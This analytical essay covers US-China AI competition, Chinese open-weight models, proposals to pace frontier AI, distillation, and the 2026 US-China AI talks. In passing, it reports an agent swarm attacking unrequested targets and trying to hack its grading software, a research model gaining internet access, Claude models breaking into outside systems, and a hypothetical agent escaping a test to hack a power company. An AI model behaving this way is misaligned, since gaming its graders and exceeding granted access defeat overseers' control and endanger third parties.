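American companies could easily buy American AI, so their choices are a good test of whether buyers prefer trusted systems. Many choose Chinese models instead. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report attributes the models' popularity to their low price, easy customisation and good performance. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had praised Alibaba's Qwen a year earlier as good, fast and cheap.

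Safety does not explain why companies adopt Chinese models. They went on adopting them after CAISI, the American testing centre, had published evidence that one DeepSeek model was far easier to misuse than its American rivals. A firm that uses a model to answer questions about holiday bookings loses little if someone elsewhere uses the same model to plan a cyberattack. Testing for such misuse protects the public, but it does not make the product more useful to the customer.

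Buyers care whether a model works, and they can find out in an afternoon by trying it on their own tasks. Independent testing therefore adds less than it does for an airliner, where a rare fault can stay hidden for years. Downloaded models also offer a kind of reliability that rented ones lack, because companies can run them and keep their data on their own servers, and can use the same version for as long as they like. Customers of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had no such assurance when the White House briefly banned those models.

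Governments choose differently from companies because they have secrets to protect. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, within weeks of its rise to fame. The House chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while the United States develops its own open models. Such a ban would make trust matter to thousands of companies that now look mainly at price. It would have little effect in Indonesia or Brazil, where a ministry may trust the United States no more than China.

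The number of users does not show how much power China gains from this. An American company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers need not send any money or data to China, and China cannot switch the model off. The developers gain a reputation and a large community of programmers who improve their work. The developers could also have trained a model to behave in hidden ways that testers would struggle to detect. The House report warns that removing the models later would take years. If so, American companies are already becoming dependent on them, although Chinese officials cannot yet use that dependence as a threat.

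## How much of its lead would the United States lose by slowing down?

American AI companies are about six months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States can slow down and stay in front only if it loses less than that. The loss depends largely on how much of China's progress comes from copying American companies, because a country that copies the leader tends to slow down when the leader does. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued since 2025 that a country can give up part of its lead to improve safety, and in autumn 2026 he turned the idea into proposals for a law.

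### Spending a lead on safety

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the main argument against American AI laws, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, "absolutely correct". He proposed widening the lead with export controls and then using some of it to make American systems safe. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months on safety and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, neither could risk waiting. Amodei presented this as a guess and said it might be futile.

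The United States never gained the two-year lead. A quarter of a six-month lead is about six weeks, which is also the minimum delay Anthropic announced for its next model in November 2026.

By then Amodei wanted much more time, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their work. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have studied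 those problems in them.

The September essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. The other two steps are coordination among democracies, including limits on speed, and talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

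On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The government could block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to improve the abilities of later ones. The wait is meant to keep AI from building its successors faster than people can check them.

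Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also backs three bills that would tighten export controls. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer to worries about China is that there are other ways to hold China back and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

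The American lead is long enough for some precautions, but "an extra year or two" is two to four times as long as that lead. The United States could take that much time only if China slowed down too, by agreement or because it had less to copy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, goes further. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, thinks many years of slowdown are needed and that this probably requires an international agreement. It favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, it would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

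### Capture, cartels and gifts

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned in June that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). But in September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He objected only to what they wanted from the government, which was to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to create an approval process that would override product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

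Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves, for instance by asking for tests that smaller competitors cannot afford.

The charge has some basis. Drug regulation hurt small American companies much more than large ones, and a speed limit could preserve the current ranking of AI companies, with Anthropic at the top. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of a company that asks for a slower race while it is winning. But Karpf concludes, contrary to Sacks, that the industry needs rules and should not write them itself.

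Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. The waiting period would most delay whichever company had the strongest model, and a newcomer far from the frontier would not have to wait at all. Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have obeyed the new law, which a company seeking protection would be unlikely to request. He and Sacks disagree about whether liability is enough. Liability works poorly for the disasters Amodei fears most, because a company cannot fully pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

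Sacks's positions in June and September are also hard to reconcile. If China would use an American delay to catch up, it would do so whether a law or a private decision caused the delay.

The writer Elliot Leavy makes the China argument more directly in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). He thinks a country can win in AI by providing the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, or by being the first to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks Amodei's plan would hurt the United States in both efforts. Requiring tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model does not suit open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

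Leavy is right that nobody can recall a downloaded model, so a strict duty to recall models would end open releases of the strongest ones. If the law covered only those, it need not affect the smaller models that many businesses use. The download figure probably overstates Qwen's reach, because automated systems download the same model repeatedly. A slowdown would help China reach superintelligence first only if it used up most of the United States' lead.

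It also matters how much the lead is worth. An article in Lawfare quotes Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere", but disputes the idea of a race that the United States must win whatever the consequences. Schumer's warning does not explain what China could do with a lead of a few months that the United States could not undo a few months later. The best explanation so far is that a small lead might keep growing as AI speeds up AI research. But Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that there is good evidence that AI is rapidly taking over research work, and much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress.

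### A year at half speed

Suppose, for illustration, that the American lead is eight months and American companies work at half their normal speed for a year. They make six months' worth of progress. If Chinese companies rely entirely on their own work, they make twelve months' worth, and the lead falls to two months.

Now suppose half of China's progress depends on copying the American frontier. Only that half slows down with the American companies, so China moves at three-quarters speed. It makes nine months' worth of progress, and the lead falls to five months. If all of China's progress depends on copying, both countries move at half speed and the lead stays at eight months.

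In general, if the lead is *L* months, the leader works at a fraction *s* of its normal speed for *T* months, and a share *c* of the follower's progress comes from copying, then

new lead = *L* − (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)*T*.

The United States currently leads by about six months. A year at half speed would eliminate that lead if China copied nothing, but would leave three months of it if half of China's progress came from copying.

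This formula assumes that Chinese companies' copying would slow as soon as the United States slowed down. That assumption understates how much of its lead the United States would lose, because Chinese companies would still have eight months of American advances to copy on the first day of the slowdown. The right-hand column below instead assumes that copying slows gradually as the gap closes, as in Gan's race model.

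| Share of China's progress that comes from copying | Lead after a year if copying slows at once | Lead after a year if China can still copy older advances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 2 months |
| Half | 5 months | 3.8 months |
| All | 8 months | 4.9 months |

Copying therefore protects the leader less than the simple version implies, but the loss is partly temporary. When American companies return to full speed, Chinese companies that depend on copying have less to copy than before, so they fall behind again and the lead slowly grows back. The lead does not return by itself if the rival does its own research.

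### How Chinese companies copy American AI

*Distillation*, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers, is the channel with the most public evidence. The company avoids the trial and error of working out how to produce good answers, but it still has to build a capable model to train. The stronger model's developer usually forbids distillation, so the company needs accounts that hide its identity.

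In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Tokenfeed. The count is Anthropic's own, and the company wants stricter laws against distillation. The exchanges are a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of words in a model's main training data, but distillation does not require much. DeepSeek reported in its January 2025 paper on R1 that several smaller models became much better at reasoning after training on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. Anthropic's figure is about twenty times as large, though it is the total for three companies.

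Published research is legal to copy and probably matters a great deal, though nobody has measured how much. American companies can learn from it too, since DeepSeek describes its methods in more detail than the leading American companies do. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had made some important innovations of its own, so China's progress cannot all come from copying. He also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

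Companies can also gain knowledge by hiring people from their rivals, and some of those people may steal it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's confidential files on AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies. Unlike distillation, theft can expose work that a company has never released. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that spies could take a lab's better algorithms even if the lab never used them to build a dangerous model.

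There are only a few rough estimates of the combined effect of all this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that smuggled chips and stolen advances could keep China one to two years behind instead of four to five. The gap is now shorter than either figure, and the estimate does not separate the effect of the chips from that of the stolen knowledge. Anthropic's scenario of a 12- to 24-month lead implies that distillation and the evasion of export controls together shorten the lead by at least six months. Gan's scenario assumes that copying provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

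Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, but estimates of the lead have not grown. Sacks put it at six to nine months in June, and the writer Dan Wang gave the same range in November. If Chinese companies had relied only on their own work at its old pace, they should have fallen further behind. They may be copying each advance after a roughly fixed delay, or they may have sped up their own research with AI. The estimates are also too rough to reveal a change of a month or two.

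Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that copying is a reason for American rules, because if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. One of their proposals would require each company to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. In Gan's model, American labs stay ahead with half that share. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so that auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety.

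### The pauses of 2026

American companies have already slowed down several times. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

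OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world.

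OpenAI therefore lost some weeks and stayed near the front, but its pause is only weak evidence about a national slowdown, because Anthropic and Google kept working. The American lead depends on the best American model, whichever company makes it, and a pause by one company need not delay that model.

Anthropic chose to postpone pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining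 to January* (2026).

### Why six weeks may cost only three days

Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher, which would still be less than 10 percent of the six weeks.

This is probably because Anthropic delayed a training run, not its research. During the six weeks, its researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models, with help from the strong models they already have. The run that starts in January can use whatever they discover in November and December, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls such a stock of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". If the delay frees chips for experiments, the researchers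 may find some improvements sooner.

The estimate seems to cover only the delayed start. Moving 100 people off work on stronger models could slow Anthropic more than that delay, because it reduces the research that would otherwise make up the lost time.

The figure means that the delay hardly endangers the American lead, though critics can also cite it as proof that the delay hardly matters. Losing two or three days is a very small sacrifice if Anthropic can use the six weeks to fix its security. But if it needs more time before dangerous AI exists, it has gained almost none.

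### When AI speeds up AI research

A waiting period works differently because it stops researchers from using their best tool. The AI Futures Project has modelled this too. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest model to estimate how long superintelligence would be delayed, so their results are not an independent check. The table shows the median delays.

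| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

A 60-day wait can delay progress by more than 60 days because each model helps to build the next. If researchers start using a new model late, its successor arrives late and must then wait too. The delays stay fairly small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is usually only a little worse. Lifland's figures also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

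Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland calls the 14 days "non-negligible" but wants a longer wait.

If China did not slow down at all, a 60-day wait would make the United States lose about four months of its six-month lead by the time superintelligence was developed, and a 14-day wait a little over one month. Even in this unfavourable case, the United States would therefore just about keep its lead under Amodei's proposal, but a much longer wait might eliminate it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest, as one option, letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. With a lead of only six months, American researchers would then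 be working with weaker AI than their Chinese competitors, though with far more chips.

A law would also need to close a gap in the waiting period, which restricts only how developers use a new model in their own research. If they sold access to the model during the wait, a Chinese company could use false accounts to distil it, or to do research with it before the developers themselves were allowed to. Delaying the public release as well would prevent this, but developers would lose two or three months' sales.

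As AI speeds up research, each month of delay also gives up more progress. If AI doubles the speed of progress, a six-month lead contains a year of progress at the old rate, and a six-week halt gives up about three months of it. This is a reason to slow down early, but researchers can learn more about safety from stronger models, which is a reason to wait. Westover warns against waiting too long, because nobody knows how well attempts to slow down will work.

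A waiting period partly avoids this choice because its effect grows with the speed of progress. Researchers lose little when models improve slowly, since a 60-day-old model is then nearly as good as the newest one, but when models improve fast it is far behind. Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

### Could better security pay for a slowdown?

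In the first version of the worked example, where half of China's progress comes from copying, a year at half speed reduces the lead from eight months to five. If better security also stopped half of the copying, the lead would fall only to 6.5 months. If it stopped all of the copying, the lead would stay at eight months. Security could offset the whole slowdown in this example only because China relies so heavily on copying, and it would not reduce the loss at all against a rival that did all its own research.

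Better security also means that the United States loses more of its lead for each month of slowdown. With copying unchecked, it would lead by eight months at full speed and five at half speed, a loss of three months. With copying stopped, it would lead by 14 months at full speed and eight at half speed, a loss of six. People who favour a slowdown often say both that it would slow China too and that security would protect the lead. Both can be true to some extent, but the better the security, the less an American slowdown would slow China.

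Companies can protect the files that contain a model's parameters by limiting who can reach them and watching for unusual transfers, which is partly why Anthropic wanted its six weeks. These measures don't prevent distillation, because the copying company uses the same public service as everyone else. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that a distilled model often picks up the mannerisms of the original, so developers might design a statistical test to detect it, though only after the copy has been made. Some companies hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which leaves less to learn from, and they can also check their customers more carefully. A company that wanted to stop nearly all distillation would have to keep its best models from most of the public, and would lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

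## Would China match American restraint or exploit it?

If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese companies that copy them would slow down too, whatever their government wanted. The Chinese government could add to this slowdown by limiting its companies, or reduce it by helping them exploit American restraint. It could also carry on as before. Its choice would depend on what it wants from AI and whether it believed the Americans had really slowed down.

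### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks the race is largely a story told in America. He argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West describes AI as a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him calling the American-Chinese race for global dominance "a fiction" in significant respects. He adds that many of the people who promote it stand to gain investment or lighter regulation, and that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought only Washington was spreading the idea of a race to superintelligence.

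Ó hÉigeartaigh does not deny that China competes in AI. As *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out, a country can seek a general technological advantage without trying to build superintelligence.

The Chinese leadership's public statements mostly support him. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should concentrate on putting AI to use, and that the technology brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan for international cooperation on data, computing power, open-source development and applications. These goals suit a country that wants to use AI widely and have others adopt its systems, but China's public plans would look much the same if it also had a secret programme to build superintelligence.

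Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said since 2023 that his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu had a commercial reason to predict AI that needs a lot of it. Even so, some important people in China are now aiming for superintelligence.

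Some Chinese scientists take the danger of superintelligence seriously. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed an international statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

China's spending on AI does not suggest that it is racing. Analysts at Bank of America estimated that Chinese companies and governments would invest $84 billion to $98 billion in AI in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta alone spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects that year, much of it for AI. The Bank of China has promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan, but that includes loans and is spread over five years, at about $28 billion a year. But China's low spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition, because Chinese companies can't spend money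 on chips that the United States will not sell them.

The H200 is a better test, because Chinese companies can buy it with a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably buy every good chip on offer, while one preparing for a long competition might accept a delay to avoid depending on American suppliers. Bessent's remark is therefore evidence against China racing to superintelligence, but not against a long-term challenge. The evidence is weak, because he was defending his own government's sales policy and Chinese companies also smuggle and rent better chips.

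As far as outsiders can tell, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the Chinese leadership, but less so about the companies. A country can catch up without racing, though. Chinese companies that only wanted to sell better chatbots would keep working during an American pause and narrow the lead, even if they had no plan to exploit the pause. The leadership's aims matter more for what the state would do next. Leaders who do not think they are racing to superintelligence have less reason to order a sprint when the Americans slow down, and they might accept limits on something they are not trying to build. But they could change their minds, especially if American officials keep telling them that the winner will take everything.

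### Chinese reactions to the slowdown debate

A Global Times article treated Amodei's slowdown and Washington's refusal as two ways of containing China. In it, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

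The newspaper had itself reported on the danger two days earlier, in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). It reported that Claude models had broken into outside systems and that OpenAI considered one of its own models a critical cybersecurity risk. In the same article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned that rivalry could leave the major powers without basic safeguards, but also said that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages.

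Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators believed the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

These commentators do not speak for Xi, and a state newspaper chooses which experts to quote. Ma's prediction that no company would slow down was also at least partly wrong, since Anthropic postponed its next training run in November. But the suspicion has some basis. Amodei asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay, so Chinese readers could conclude from the essay itself that the plan would keep their country behind.

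### What makes restraint believable?

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that states can overcome this kind of suspicion with *costly signals*, actions that a state would take if it were sincere but would lose too much by taking if it were planning to cheat. Mikhail Gorbachev's 1988 promise to withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe persuaded many Western leaders more than his speeches had, because a Soviet Union planning to attack would have needed the tanks.

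Gan's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt show why cost alone is not enough. If two states race, each gets 1.0. A sincere state, which has the stag hunt payoffs, would get 2.5 if its rival trusted it and both were careful, so it gains 1.5 from being trusted. An insincere state, which has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, would get 3.2 by racing against a rival it had fooled, so it gains 2.2.

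The insincere state gains more from being believed. If both kinds of state lose the same amount by making a gesture, the insincere one will accept any loss that the sincere one would, so the gesture does not prove sincerity. For a signal to be convincing, the sincere state would have to lose less than 1.5 by sending it, and the insincere one more than 2.2. That is possible if the state gives up something it would need mainly for racing, as Gorbachev did with his tanks.

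Most of what American companies have done so far would not pass this test. Anthropic's six-week delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and a company determined to win could easily accept that. A binding law would be more convincing, because Chinese officials could read it and watch courts enforce it. Letting foreign inspectors see how American companies use their largest data centres would be even more convincing, because inspections would be a serious problem for a country racing in secret and a much smaller one for a country that had really slowed down.

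Export controls make American restraint easier by protecting the country's lead, but they also make the motive for it unclear to Chinese leaders. A United States that only wanted to stay dominant might also combine a modest slowdown with tighter controls.

The controls may still be justified, because without them American politicians might refuse to slow down at all, and then there would be no signal to weaken. Making some of the controls conditional could preserve part of their benefit and part of the signal. For instance, the United States could offer to license more chips if China accepted inspections. But the offer might have little influence if China is as uninterested in the H200 as Bessent thinks, and the United States could not take back chips already sold if China later cheated.

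Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends the opposite approach, which is to keep export controls out of the safety talks and have the two sides build confidence by exchanging methods for dealing with narrowly defined technical risks. Limits on releasing models might follow. This would stop disputes over chips from blocking useful technical work, but it would leave the main Chinese complaint unaddressed.

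### What could inspectors check?

Even sincere states often fail to agree on limits, because each wants proof that the other is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspection is the main obstacle, because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help an attacker. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection would catch cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack, and often no such level exists.

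Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on the people who protected Saddam Hussein. So Iraq had good reason to obstruct inspectors even where it had no weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in the great powers' arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

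In later work with Tristan Volpe, Vaynman argued that the hardest technologies to control are those that are used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian versions look alike. AI fits both descriptions. The same data centre can run a chatbot and software for planning air strikes, and an inspector who entered it might see the private data of banks and hospitals.

Some parts of AI are much easier to check than others, though.

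| What inspectors would check | How they could do it | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of AI chips | Sales records, satellite images, electricity use, visits | Targets for sabotage, smuggling routes |
| Large training runs | Records kept by the chips, random checks | Training methods, unless the records hide them |
| Abilities of a released model | Their own tests | Very little |
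| Small experiments and new algorithms | Almost no reliable way | A company's most valuable secrets |
| Military use | Almost no reliable way | War plans |

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) makes the best-known proposal for checking training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the owner would keep a record of every large run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their fingerprints matched the declared runs. A fingerprint does not reveal the model's parameters, so the owner could prove what it had done without handing over the model.

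Random checks can be surprisingly effective. If a fraction *f* of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors checked *n* of them, they would catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If one chip in a hundred took part in a run, 300 checks would give a 95 percent chance of catching it. The American rule on rented computing power sets its threshold at about 760 H200s. For the same chance of catching a run of that size among a million chips, inspectors would need about 3,900 checks, which is a lot of work but not impossible.

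The calculation assumes that the country has declared all its chips. China would have to declare its smuggled chips too, which would show the United States how Chinese companies had evaded export controls. China might well refuse an agreement on those terms unless the United States promised not to punish anyone.

A limit on large runs would also need constant revision. If algorithms keep getting six times more efficient each year, a model that requires 60,000 chips today will require fewer than 2,000 in two years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller runs, and they could hardly check the research behind these efficiency gains. A treaty on the largest data centres seems feasible, but it would gradually lose its effect.

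### The talks of 2026

The two governments are far from agreeing such a treaty. Their officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated that dialogue mainly as a way to stabilise relations, as it had earlier talks on climate. The Americans put the National Security Council and the State Department in charge and concentrated on risks.

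Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Before the next summit, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents that threatened national security.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. The leaders agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents and what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November. The White House announced that both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still called it artificial intelligence. *China and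 the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two sides also planned a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

The September statements contained no limit on AI development, no inspections and no definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what the two governments would have to tell each other. Nearly two months later, nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

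The Americans did not want the talks to go much further. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as writing that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But trade relations were getting worse. A few days earlier, Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had expressed "serious concern" to Bessent about new American restrictions (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury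 secretary, trade representative*, 2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented computing power.

That rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. He also rejected global rules for AI at the wider summit that day (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

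The main result became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. This would go beyond the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how far. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The second wording would still allow a drone to choose its own target in a small operation. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

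Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue, so the leaders' meeting may have taken its place. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Shared interest or empty promises?

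Optimists can point out that the two governments have discussed AI at three summits in seven months, during a trade dispute, and that both have something to gain. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A text published by Tsinghua University warns of this kind of misunderstanding and adds that neither country benefits if AI helps small groups make biological weapons. After the May summit, scholars at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

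Pessimists can answer that the talks bind nobody. A warning channel works only if someone uses it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that, in both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models are often not the officials with authority. Even a sincere promise by the two presidents could therefore go unfulfilled.

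Both readings fit the record, because a government that intended to race would also want a warning channel. It would give up almost nothing by having one, and the channel could prevent an accidental war. The talks therefore show that both governments want to avoid certain accidents, but they are little evidence of whether China would slow its own companies if the Americans slowed theirs. Better evidence would be conduct that is inconvenient for a country trying to exploit a pause.

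| Area | Would suggest that China is matching restraint | Would suggest that China is exploiting it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Officials report a serious failure of a Chinese model before outsiders discover it | They conceal a failure that later becomes public |
| Rules | They require safety tests for powerful models that companies use only internally | They exempt leading developers from existing tests |
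| Computing power | They declare the largest data centres or admit inspectors | They give a secret frontier project a large share of the country's chips |
| Copying | They punish companies that distil American models through false accounts | They help companies steal or distil more while American labs pause |
| Pace | Leading companies delay large training runs after American companies do | Leading companies bring large training runs forward |

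No single sign would show whether China was matching American restraint or exploiting it. A Chinese company might delay a training run because it was short of chips, or bring one forward because a domestic competitor was about to release a better model. Demands for more American chips would be ambiguous too, since a sincere government would want them as much as an insincere one. Several of these signs together would be much stronger evidence, especially if they appeared soon after a binding American limit.

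Washington has imposed no lasting limit on American companies, so China has not yet had any national restraint to match or exploit. If the new Congress passed a law like the one Amodei proposes, the first useful evidence of China's response would probably come from the copying row of the table. American companies can spot suspicious accounts on their own services within days, while a hidden training run could take months to discover.
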